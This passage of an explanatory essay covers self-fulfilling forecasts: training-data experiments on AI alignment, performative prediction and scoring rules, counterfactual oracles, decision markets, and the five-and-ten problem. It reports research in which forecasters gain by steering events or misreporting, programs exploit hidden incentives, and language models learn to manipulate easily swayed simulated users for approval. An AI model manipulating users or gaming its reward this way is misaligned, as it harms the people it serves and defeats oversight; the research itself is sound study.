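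On Tice and colleagues' questions, the versions scored in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. On most conversation-based tests, the two versions with extra documents behaved about equally well. In *agentic* tests, where a model carries out a task over several steps and may have a chance to cheat or hide what it has done, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

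The two experiments don't contradict each other, because Tice and colleagues tested only choices between two written options. Their models were too weak for agentic tasks, so nobody knows whether those models would have behaved better in such tasks. OpenAI's models also reasoned before answering, which may have made their answers depend less on expectations learned from the documents.

The amount of text also differed. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens (words or parts of words), while Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion for their main models. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Tice and colleagues added only 500 million tokens about aligned AI, at the very end of the main training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after its training as an assistant, close to the 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. A larger model might still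 need more documents, or need them earlier.

The further training is harder to rule out as an explanation. Tice and colleagues' assistant training included examples of safe behaviour, but not the long practice at solving problems that OpenAI used. OpenAI found that this practice affected behaviour more than the documents did on the tests least like the documents. To find out which difference matters, researchers would need to vary the documents, the further training and the model size separately, and give every version the same agentic tests.

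It is also unclear whether the predictions in the documents matter at all. In OpenAI's conversation tests, both versions trained with extra documents behaved at least as well as the version without them, even though half of the documents described AI systems behaving badly. On a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the version trained on the bad examples did best. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment may make it more prominent to the model. It also warns that the extra documents may have helped the models recognise tests. Researchers could check the first suggestion by adding documents that discuss AI safety without saying what an AI did. If those improved behaviour just as much, the forecasts in the original documents would probably not be the cause.

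## Does rewarding accuracy teach a forecaster to steer events?

The participants in the Amsterdam price experiments could do little to exploit their influence on the price they were paid to forecast, because each supplied only one of the six forecasts. A forecaster with more influence and a good idea of how the event responds to her forecast can raise her score by describing the event more accurately or by making it easier to predict. Making it easier to predict can raise her score even if it requires a forecast she knows is wrong.

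### When exaggeration pays

A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting her true belief, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast p earns 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − 2p² if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% therefore earns 0.92 or −0.28. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

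The middle term penalizes misreporting, and the last term penalizes uncertainty, which is largest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. A weather forecaster can't change q, so she does best by reporting p = q, which makes the middle term zero. If the chance of rain is 70%, her expected score is 0.58 if she reports 70% and 0.56 if she reports 80%.

Now suppose the forecast has some influence, with the response function

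f(p) = 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7).

The honest forecast is still 70%, which remains correct after its release and scores 0.58. But a forecast of 80% raises the true probability to 72.5% and scores 0.59. The exaggeration lowers her score by about 0.011, while the more predictable event raises it by about 0.021. If she exaggerates further, to 90%, her score falls back to 0.58.

If the true probability instead falls as her forecast rises, so that f(p) = 0.7 − 0.25(p − 0.7), her best-scoring forecast is about 67%. This understatement raises the true probability to about 71%. In both cases she pushes the event's probability away from 50%, and her score doesn't depend on whether that is good or bad for anyone else.

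Steering sometimes has good effects. Suppose a lender charges more to people with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default, so that a forecast of p leads to a default rate of f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p. The honest forecast is 20%, because 20% of borrowers then default. But a forecast of zero scores best, and it lowers the default rate to 10%. The borrowers benefit, although the lender charges them too little for their actual risk.

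The result is worse in the bank run described by Oesterheld and colleagues. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if announced, and the quadratic rule gives 10% and 90% the same expected score, 0.82. But announcing that a run is certain gets the highest expected score of any forecast, 0.89, because the run then happens about 95% of the time. A forecast of zero would keep the risk at 8% and score 0.84.

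### How large the error can be

Under the quadratic rule, unless the best-scoring forecast is 0% or 100%, its distance from the true probability equals the slope of the response function times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the first example, this is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, the gap between the forecast of 80% and the true probability of 72.5%.

The best-scoring forecast is therefore exactly right only if its influence is zero at that point or the forecast is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general result for smooth proper scoring rules. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0% and 100% has zero probability of being exactly right. Weak influence makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it.

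The size of the error also depends on the scoring rule. Let G(p) be the score that an honest forecaster expects when the true probability is p. The slope of G measures how much she gains when the event becomes more likely, and its curvature measures how heavily the rule punishes misreporting. With two possible outcomes, the error is at most

slope of f × (slope of G ÷ curvature of G),

ignoring the signs of the slopes. A designer can make the ratio in brackets as small as she likes by choosing an exponential rule, G(p) = e^(kp), for which it is 1/k. With the response slope of 0.25 and k = 25, the forecast would be off by at most one percentage point.

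Under that rule, the penalty for a small misreport is about 270,000 times as large near 75% as near 25%. A person might have millions of dollars at stake on one question and a few cents on another, and an AI system trained this way might learn little about the low-stakes questions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with such a tight limit on error has this problem, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the limit shrinks.

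The exponential rule also favours some correct forecasts over others. In the bank example, it would favour the one near 90%, because G rises with p. Reversing the rule would favour the one near 10%, but the designer would have to know in advance which outcome she preferred.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given strength. When the forecaster's influence is weak, the remaining error is at least proportional to that influence. Someone forecasting an election with three candidates could therefore have a reason to misreport under any proper scoring rule.

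Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters scored with the quadratic rule to see how large these errors might be. When there were two outcomes and the event's probability changed in a straight line with the forecast, the largest error was half the slope, for slopes up to 0.5. A forecaster could therefore be off by as much as 25 percentage points. Steeper slopes reduced the largest error, because the event's probability was then closer to the forecast, even when the forecast was extreme.

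They also generated 1,000 random responses with five possible outcomes and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them, abandoning the rest because they took too long. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The location of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of the influence did. Because the responses were randomly generated and many were strong, these figures are little evidence of how far a real forecaster's predictions would be from the true probabilities.

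### The model that fits and the model that wins

Machine-learning researchers call this problem *performative prediction*, a term Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced in 2020. They study whole models, which may have millions of adjustable numbers, rather than single forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that trains a model on past loans. Once the bank starts using the model, people with high predicted risk pay higher interest and default more often, and some applicants change their payment habits to look safer. The bank's new data therefore differ from the training data.

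Like the stable forecasts described earlier, a performatively stable model does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces. A model is *performatively optimal* if it does at least as well on the data it produces as any other model would do on the data that other model would produce. In the first example, 70% is stable and 80% is optimal. A forecast of 80% isn't stable because the event then happens 72.5% of the time, and a forecast of 72.5% would have scored better on those outcomes.

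*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares stable and optimal models to two kinds of equilibrium in game theory. A stable model is like a move in a Nash equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other is doing. An optimal model is like the choice of a leader who moves first and accounts for the followers' reaction.

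Repeated retraining tends to bring a forecast to a stable value, much as the pollster's revisions settled on 50%. A forecaster who starts at 80% and refits after each batch of outcomes moves to 72.5%, then 70.6%, then 70.2%. She takes the latest data as given, so she never discovers that 80% scores better.

Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that finding the optimal model is usually much harder than finding a stable one, because it means learning how people would respond to many different models. Optimality is also harder to confirm. A developer can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to check that it is optimal, she has to compare it with every alternative on the data that alternative would produce. Ordinary retraining is therefore unlikely to find the optimal model by accident, but a developer who tries out many models on the public might.

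Perdomo and his colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges to a single stable model if ρ = Lβ/α is below 1. Here L is how far the data shift when the model changes, β is how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss (the penalty for errors), and α is how sharply the loss curves around the best model. Each round of retraining cuts the distance to the stable model to at most ρ times its previous value. In the example, ρ is 0.25.

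Just above that threshold, stable models still exist when people respond smoothly, but Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding one becomes *PPAD-complete*, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. Finding a stable model is this hard even with a quadratic loss and a straight-line response. If the developer wants to be within 0.001 of stability, by the paper's measure, some problems are already this hard when ρ is about 1.07. The result concerns the worst cases among models with many adjustable numbers, so an editor choosing one percentage for a newspaper doesn't face this difficulty.

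If the response jumps, as it did for the dam operator, there may be no stable model. In an example from the 2020 paper, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who refits to the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. But if she refits to the average of all past outcomes, her forecasts settle around 0.5, starting with 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57.

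In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) show that this works generally. They consider *no-regret* methods, whose average loss eventually comes close to that of the best single model for the same data. If a developer runs such a method and then picks at random among all the models it produced, the resulting mixture is approximately stable however people respond. This is because having no regret and being stable both mean that no single model would have done much better on the data that arrived.

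Getting close to stability this way can require releasing a great many models. A large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen new models a year. A second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), gives a method that needs exponentially fewer releases. If ρ is at most 1, the developer can average the models in the resulting mixture to get a single stable model.

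Oesterheld and colleagues favour stability because it produces honest forecasts without giving the forecaster a reason to prefer one fixed point to another. But the starting point then determines which fixed point she reaches, as it did when the newspaper kept revising its forecast of a bank run. An editor whose forecast drifts towards 90% can still ruin the depositors without having any motive to do so.

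A market can also make forecasts nearly honest by dividing the influence among many traders. Suppose the published forecast in the first example is the average of 100 traders' reports, and each trader is paid by the quadratic rule. Each has only a hundredth of the single forecaster's influence, so in equilibrium they report about 70.1% instead of the single forecaster's 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model of a prediction market. But traders can regain the influence by coordinating their reports, and dividing it doesn't limit a trader who can affect the event directly.

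### Searching for a prophecy or drifting into one

These results show which forecasts score best, but not whether a system trained to be accurate would find them. In October 2019, the AI researcher Abram Demski published a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a powerful prediction machine whose answers affect the world it predicts. The story started a debate about whether such a machine would look for self-fulfilling forecasts.

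John_Maxwell argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) that rewarding accuracy wouldn't, by default, teach a forecaster to steer events. Current learning algorithms process data about themselves like any other data. A forecaster might know of a device called the Predict-O-Matic whose forecasts tend to come true, without treating that device as itself. He called this "dualism" because it separates the predictor from the world it predicts.

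Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, replied that training tends to favour simple models. He argued that if the data force a system to model its own behaviour, storing a second copy of its prediction process would be wasteful. A simpler system would use the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself, so it would in effect treat the machine in its model as itself. John_Maxwell answered that a system doesn't automatically have knowledge of itself, any more than people understand neuroscience because they have brains. Neither had an experiment to settle the matter.

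Another reply, from Lukas Finnveden, depends less on what the machine knows about itself. If developers train it on a fixed set of past events, its predictions can't change the answers it is scored on. But if they score its live predictions against what happens next, training could favour versions that make their predictions come true. John_Maxwell objected that gradient descent, the standard training method, treats the data as fixed when calculating how to adjust the model.

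Both can be right, because they describe different kinds of training. Suppose that, with the response function from the first example, one version of a system says 70% and another says 80%. Gradient descent on the observed outcomes pulls the second version towards 72.5%, and eventually to 70%. But if developers run both versions and keep the one with the better score, they keep the one that says 80%. Finnveden expected this kind of selection to produce systems that find fixed points, but here it produces one that misses the fixed point, because a slightly false forecast scores better.

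Demski doubted that searching for fixed points differs sharply from drifting into them. He imagined a person who often asks the machine what they are going to do, and tends to do what it predicts if they can see how. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make them more regular still. The machine and the person reach a fixed point together, even though the learning algorithm isn't searching for one. If the machine learns to foresee this process, it may predict the fixed point straight away.

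In another reply, Vanessa Kosoy gave a simple model of drift. On each round, a machine announces A or B, choosing each about as often as it has happened so far. If it announces B, B always happens. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time. B's share of past outcomes therefore tends to grow until the machine almost always announces B, even though the machine doesn't model the effect of its announcements. This can take an extremely long time: starting from ten rounds split evenly, B's expected share after a million rounds is only about 55%. With such a small difference between A and B, early luck would matter far more than the drift.

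*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a follow-up to Maxwell's post, describes other ways that forecasts can become self-fulfilling. A system that believes some predictor is always right may keep revising its picture of the future until it reaches a fixed point, where the predictor's forecast agrees with the events that follow it. Two systems that have no information about themselves but can see each other's forecasts could also move towards a fixed point together. Keeping a system from learning about itself is therefore not enough to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts.

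### Experiments with hidden incentives

In 2020, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested whether a change in training could teach a system to exploit its influence on its own future data. In one test, a simple program chose between two actions. One gave a higher immediate reward but lowered the reward on the next step, as in a prisoner's dilemma between the program and its later self. The researchers wanted the program to maximize only its current reward, so it passed if it chose the higher immediate reward.

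Some programs failed once the researchers added an outer layer of training that ran many copies and replaced the worst performers with variants of the best. Copies that set themselves up for easier rewards did better overall, so the outer layer kept them. Q-learning, a common learning method, also failed in some cases without that layer. The programs passed when the researchers regularly moved them between environments, because each then faced a situation that another had created.

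These were tiny programs in artificial settings, and they earned rewards instead of issuing forecasts. The experiment is still relevant to the disagreement between Finnveden and Maxwell, because selection among copies taught the programs something that the inner training was not meant to teach.

In a later test, reported in 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues rewarded language models for positive feedback from simulated users, and some models learned to manipulate those users to get it. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. This shows that current training methods can teach a model to exploit even rare chances to influence users. It doesn't show that a system rewarded for accurate forecasts would do the same, because approval is easier to gain by manipulation than accuracy is.

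### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to remove the incentive for *oracles*, AI systems that answer questions but don't act in the world. A device has a small chance, say 1%, of sealing the oracle's answer before anyone can read it, and the oracle is scored only on sealed answers. People read the other answers. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this a *counterfactual oracle* because it always answers as though nobody will read its answer.

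The oracle can't raise its score by influencing readers, because nobody reads its answer when the score counts. But the answer may be wrong when people do read it. Suppose the event in the first example has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle forecasts 60%, and if people read this, the true probability becomes 67.5%. Readers should treat the answer as a projection for a world without the forecast, with the same limits as the dam operator's projection for shut gates.

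Learning is also slow, since 1,000 questions yield only about ten scores. The operators must never open the sealed answers, even when one of them might contain a warning of a disaster. Sealing one oracle's answer also doesn't stop people from acting on another's. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* suggests asking what would happen if people ignored every such predictor. If the answer is worrying, people can ask what would happen if they took a particular action.

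### One projection for each action

People could instead ask for a projection for each action, as the dam operator did, but they can usually check only the projection for the action they take. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this limitation can give a forecaster a reason to misreport even under a proper scoring rule. The same problem affects *decision markets*, in which traders bet on what would follow each option and the organiser uses the prices to choose.

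Suppose a manager will pick whichever of two projects has the better chance of success. Project A has a 60% chance and project B has a 10% chance. If the forecaster reports these chances truthfully, the manager picks A and she expects a quadratic score of 0.52. If she says that A has no chance, the manager picks B, the worse project, and she expects 0.82 because B's failure is easy to predict. Her record looks excellent, and nobody finds out that she lied about A because the manager never tries it.

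The manager could reward the forecaster when the chosen project succeeds, so that she wants A chosen too. But this means building the manager's preferences into the reward, which is difficult when the choice affects more than one measurable result.

In 2014, Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed randomising the choice instead. The manager picks the project that looks better 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the choice he made. A score on the unlikely project is therefore multiplied by 100. On average, each projection contributes its full score whichever project the manager favours. The forecaster earns an average of 0.52 + 0.82 = 1.34 by reporting honestly, but only −0.20 + 0.82 = 0.62 by lying about A.

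This requires the manager to choose the worse project one time in a hundred, which lowers his average chance of success by only half a percentage point. The same rule would be unacceptable if the worse option were to leave the gates shut before a severe flood. But if the operator would never do that, the forecaster can predict anything about it with no penalty for being wrong. The method therefore works worst for disastrous options, where a planner most needs honest projections. The forecaster's rewards also become very erratic, because much of her total comes from a few unlikely choices.

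### Making forecasters compete

Rubi Hudson, one of Oesterheld's co-authors, proposed another solution in a 2024 paper, *Joint Scoring Rules*. The manager asks two forecasters about every project and pays each one her own score minus the other's. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering him towards an easy-to-predict project, since both forecasters find it equally easy. If one falsely says that A has no chance and the other correctly says 60%, the manager can still pick A, and the liar then expects to score 0.72 less than the other forecaster.

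Hudson proves that under this arrangement the manager can identify his preferred action and take it every time, without randomising. In toy experiments, systems trained to compete predicted more accurately and led to better decisions. This training could also remove manipulative behaviour that a system had learned earlier.

The argument works best when the forecasters know the same things. If one knows much more about project B than her rival does, she would like the manager to choose B because her advantage is greatest there. Two copies of the same AI system would have the same knowledge, but they might also make the same mistakes, in which case the manager would learn nothing from their agreement.

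Competition between forecasters also doesn't determine which forecast they make when more than one would prove correct. If two forecasters both give a bank a 90% chance of a run, and depositors' reactions make that forecast correct, neither outscores the other.

### A predictor without goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would aim to give the probability that follows from the evidence, whatever effect the answer might have. They hope researchers could use it to speed up science and to check whether an action proposed by another AI system was too dangerous to allow.

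This would remove the reward for choosing an answer because of its consequences, but the answer would still have consequences. If someone asks how likely a bank run is once depositors have read the answer, the system has to model their reaction, and several answers may be correct. The designers must then specify which one to report, or have the system give a projection for each possible announcement and let people choose. A user could also ask which action is most likely to achieve some goal, take that action, and ask again. The predictor and the user together would then behave like an agent, even if the predictor had no goals.

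Bengio and colleagues' proposal is a research plan that still needs testing on a system capable enough to influence events. How developers choose between versions would matter as much as how they train each one. If they release several predictors and keep the one whose published forecasts turn out most accurate, they may select one whose errors happen to make events more predictable.

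## Can an agent predict its own choice while it is still choosing?

A planner has to make its own decisions, while a predictor without goals can leave them to its users. What the planner expects to happen may also depend on what it is about to do. Professor Procrastinate could plan around his habit of not writing reviews because the writing lay in the future. It is less clear that he can predict his reply to the invitation in the same way while he is still deciding on it.

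The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that an agent shouldn't predict its own choice while it is still choosing. Levi's slogan was that *deliberation crowds out prediction*. If they are right, a deliberating agent can project the outcome of each option but can't forecast which one it will take. Researchers who study programs that reason about themselves have found a related problem, in which a program's knowledge of its own behaviour leads it to make an obviously bad choice.

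### A weak thesis and a strong one

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the idea. According to the weak thesis, people who are choosing do not give any of their options a credence of 0 or 1. According to the strong thesis, they do not give their options any credence at all. Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine. The weak thesis allows her to think she is 70% likely to order the red, but not to be certain of it, while the strong thesis rules out both.

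The weak thesis is more intuitive, because someone already certain she will order the red seems to have nothing left to decide. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, words it more carefully, requiring only that each option remain a serious possibility, meaning that the agent's firm beliefs don't exclude it. An option could still have a probability of zero, just as an endless run of heads does without being impossible.

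The strong thesis also extends to every event whose probability depends on the choice. Suppose the dam operator projects an 8% chance of a flood if she keeps the gates shut and a 0.5% chance if she releases water early. If she puts the overall risk at 2% while she is still deciding, she must think she is 80% likely to release the water, because 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2%. The strong thesis therefore implies that she cannot give any overall probability of a flood until she has decided. She would still have both projections, though, and they are all she needs to choose.

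### Betting on one's own order

Many theorists measure a person's credence by the bets she would accept. If she is equally willing to buy or sell a ticket for $45 that pays $100 if it rains, her credence in rain is 45%. Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails for a person's credences about her own choices.

Suppose the diner prefers the white wine, but would switch to the red for anything over $4. Someone offers her a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if she orders the red. She can buy it, order the red and gain $5, so she accepts. If the ticket costs $4 and pays $6, she would gain only $2, so she refuses. Both tickets cost two-thirds of what they pay, so a person betting on rain would accept both or refuse both. The diner's decision depends on how much she can gain, so we can't infer from it how likely she thought she was to order the red.

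Levi's version goes further. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if she orders the white wine, which she already prefers. She can pay up to $10 for the ticket and lose nothing, because she can then order the white. If her credence that she will order the white equals the highest share of the prize she would pay, she must be certain that she will order it. The weak thesis then implies that the red is no longer an option. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every choice, leaving nothing for principles of rational choice to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should have credences about her own choice while she is still choosing.

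Rabinowicz replies that she may be willing to buy the ticket *and* order the white without being willing to buy the ticket alone. If there is any chance she will order the red after all, she could lose money on a $10 ticket that pays $10, and she can't make any. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow lorry, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but would not accelerate if he might fail to change lanes.

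In his 2007 answer, Levi says this doubt does not apply to the example. The diner controls both the ticket purchase and the order, so if she chooses the combination, she will carry it out. To consider the ticket on its own, she would have to stop treating the order as her decision. She could then predict the order, but she would no longer be deliberating about it.

This seems a fair defence of the example, but it still relies on equating credence with a betting rate. Rabinowicz accepts that the diner has no betting rate for her current options, but concludes that betting is a bad way to measure these credences, not that they don't exist. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an example that doesn't involve a choice. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but the chance to win a million dollars for doing so would probably keep him awake worrying. The bet would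 change the credence it is supposed to measure, yet he clearly had one before anyone offered it.

Rabinowicz also describes a bet that might not change the diner's motives. She agrees on a price for a ticket that pays $100 if she orders the red, with no idea whether she will have to buy or sell it. If her credence is 70% and the price is $70, she expects to break even either way. At $60, she would expect to lose $10 if she had to sell. So if she accepts only prices at which she wouldn't expect to lose on either side, the price she agrees to reveals her credence. But once she suspects that she will be the buyer, she has a reason to order the red, and the bet again fails to measure her credence.

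Hájek has another objection to Levi's argument. Even if the diner is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet know which choice is rational. She deliberates to work that out, and until she finishes, the inferior options remain possible as far as she knows.

### What the credence would be for

Spohn also argued that credences in one's own options are useless. A person compares what would follow from each option and takes the best, however likely she was to take it. Levi agrees, and in 2007 he stressed that this was his main point. He claims that such credences contribute nothing to the decision, but not that it is incoherent to have them.

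Rabinowicz answers that a belief need not disappear just because it is useless. If the diner thought this morning that she was 70% likely to order the red, she still has the evidence for that when the waiter arrives. Such credences might even save her time, since she needn't think hard about a dish she is very unlikely to order.

In some decisions, an agent's credence about its own choice also affects which option looks best. Suppose a man choosing between two cafés wants to avoid a colleague who thinks much as he does and picks the same café 90% of the time. If his credence that he will go to the first café is p, the chance of finding the colleague there is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. If he leans towards the first café, this chance is above 50% and the second looks better, and the reverse holds if he leans towards the second. His credence therefore moves towards 50%, and he may stay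 undecided. Rabinowicz makes this point with a puzzle called Death in Damascus, and Hájek cites theories by Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius in which deliberation consists largely of such revisions. Levi rejects these theories and accepts the consequence that, if deliberation crowds out prediction, some famous puzzles that need these credences are not proper decision problems.

*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) describes the different role that the philosopher James Joyce gives to credences in one's own acts. Joyce thinks these credences help to explain how people come to act but never justify an action, so "I will probably do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning. The diner sees the order as under her control because she believes that deciding on the red will lead her to order it. As she thinks about the wines, her confidence that she will decide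 on the red rises and falls with how good it seems, and she has decided when she becomes certain.

This looks like wishful thinking, because her confidence follows her preferences instead of her evidence. Joyce answers that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. If she becomes certain that she will decide on the red, she will, and the same goes for the white. Both beliefs are fixed points, like the newspaper's two correct forecasts for the bank, so she is free to choose between them according to her preferences.

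### What counts as a credence?

Hájek argues that the strong thesis has strange effects on a person's other beliefs. If a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he picks Iraq, the thesis implies that he can't have a credence that she will worry. If he had a credence last week about which he would choose, it would have to vanish when he started deliberating and return when he finished, without any new evidence. And if he has been predicting what some unidentified person will choose, he would have to drop his prediction on learning that he is that person.

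In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. Suppose the fictional detective Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler was the murderer, then learned something important over lunch and is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% sure, but she hasn't reached a new figure either. Similarly, an airport arrivals board shows no arrival time while its flaps are turning. These examples make the gaps seem less alarming, but they don't show that a deliberating person must have one, because Miss Marple could surely give a rough figure if pressed.

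Liu and Price's main argument concerns what happens when people ask themselves what they are going to do. They imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast whose host asks each morning whether he will have toast, which calls for a decision, and whether he expects to order it tomorrow, which calls for a prediction. One day she asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today. The second question now seems to repeat the first. He can answer it only by deciding, so he has to think about toast rather than his record of ordering it. Following the philosopher Richard Moran, Liu and Price call this feature *transparency*, because the guest looks through the question about himself to the question of what to do.

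The guest's phone could still predict his order from his past breakfasts while he is making up his mind. Whether this means an agent can deliberate and predict at once depends on whether the guest and his phone count as a single agent, which they don't for someone who thinks an agent includes only what takes responsibility for the decision. Liu and Price think much of the argument over the thesis depends on definitions in this way. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a partial belief about what one will do, and Levi does not. But Joyce also holds that people may set aside the evidence of their past behaviour when they deliberate, which is close to what Levi wanted to say.

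This explains a good deal, but it doesn't settle whether people *must* set that evidence aside. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), a reply to Hájek, treats that question as the real issue and argues that he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis. The diner's past orders can matter to her decision, because having ordered the red on most visits may be a sign that she enjoys it. She would be mistaken only if she took the prediction that she will order it as a reason to do so.

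*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the more modest thesis that even with full information about a free agent who doesn't choose at random, one can't always predict what the agent will do. If so, people can predict many of their own choices but not all. A computer program is a useful test because its source code can give it something close to full information about itself.

### A program that takes the smaller bill

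Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. This is the *five-and-ten problem*. The program knows its own code and the rule that it receives whatever it takes. It follows three instructions:

1. For a fixed time, search for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y".
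2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

The second instruction could make the program take the five, even though nobody would expect it to prove that the five is worth more. Let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get five, and if I take the ten, I get nothing", and suppose the search finds a proof of P. The program then takes the five and gets five dollars, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because in formal logic "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. The program doesn't take the ten, so "if I take the ten, I get nothing" counts as true, and so would "if I take the ten, I get a million dollars".

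A proof of P would therefore lead the program to act in a way that makes P true. To show that such a proof exists, Demski and Garrabrant use a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

*Löb's theorem* applies to proof systems that are strong enough to prove statements about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can also prove P. So the system can prove that a proof of P would be correct only if it can prove P anyway. This is surprising because it seems that a reliable system should be able to prove this for every statement, including those it can't prove.

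The argument uses a statement that refers to itself. Let L be the statement "if L is provable, then P is true", and suppose that L is provable. The system can then prove L, and it can also prove that L is provable, so it can prove P. We assumed that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", so P is true. This shows that if L is provable, then P is true, which is what L states. The system can carry out the same reasoning, so it can prove L. It can then prove that L is provable, and therefore that P is true.

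In the five-and-ten problem, the program can prove from its own code that if P is provable, then P is true, because it would find the proof and take the five, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P itself, so if the search is long enough, it will find a proof and take the five.

Everything the program has proved is true. The mistake is in the second instruction, which treats "if I take the ten, I get nothing" as a projection. The correct projection is ten dollars, and the statement is true only because the program doesn't take the ten. Further proofs won't correct the mistake, since they will be consistent with P. Experience won't correct it either, since the program never takes the ten and so never sees what happens when it does.

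Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased the example by making the program take the five whenever it finds a suitable proof and the ten otherwise. A program that acted on the first proof it found about both bills might take either one, depending on the order in which it searched. But a similar difficulty arises for a program that uses probabilities instead of proofs. If it is certain that it will not take the ten, then the probability of any result given that it takes the ten is 0/0, which is undefined. This is a practical reason to accept the weak thesis.

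Ordinary planners avoid this problem too, because they treat actions as inputs. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to playing a video game, where the player is outside the game and affects it only through the controller. Treating actions as inputs is harder when the planner is part of the world it models, especially if that world contains copies of the planner or other agents who predict it.

### Doing whatever it proves it won't do

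One repair adds an instruction at the start of the program. If the program can prove that it will not take some action, it must take that action immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe". The instruction makes the program a counterpredictive device for its own proofs. If it proved that it would not take the ten, it would take the ten, making the proof's conclusion false. So if the proof system is consistent, no such proof exists within the limits of the search.

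This also removes the misleading proof of P. The program can easily prove "if I take the ten, I get ten". If it could also prove "if I take the ten, I get nothing", it could combine the two to prove that it doesn't take the ten, because it can't get both ten and nothing. The new instruction guarantees that it won't find a proof that it doesn't take the ten, so it can't find the misleading proof either. For this to work, the program has to allow slightly longer proofs when it searches for what it won't do than when it searches for what each bill yields.

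The drawback is that the program can no longer prove that it will avoid a particular action, even a terrible one. Engineers may want a dam controller to prove that it will never leave the gates shut in a severe storm. With this rule, they would have to prove it from outside, by assuming that the controller's own proof system is consistent. If that assumption were wrong, or a bug produced a faulty proof, the controller might "prove" that it would never leave the gates shut and then leave them shut for that reason. The rule also applies only to proofs, so it doesn't help a program that is 99.99% sure it will not take the ten and is wrong about what would happen if it did.

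### Acting at random now and then

Random exploration can correct such false beliefs. Suppose the program faces the two bills repeatedly and tosses a coin to choose between them on 1% of rounds. Even if it believes the five is better, it will take the ten about five times in 1,000 rounds and get ten dollars each time. The belief "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is false on those rounds. The probability of taking the ten also never falls below 0.5%, so the program no longer divides by zero.

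Exploring some actions is dangerous, and exploration can also mislead an agent, because a random action can have different results from the same action taken on purpose. Suppose people downstream of the dam clear the riverbank whenever the controller's published plan includes a release of water. A planned release then hurts nobody, but a random one isn't in the plan and catches people by surprise. If the controller has stopped planning releases, all its new evidence about them will come from random ones. That evidence is accurate for random releases, but the controller will keep wrongly predicting that planned ones are dangerous too.

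### Choosing which belief to make true

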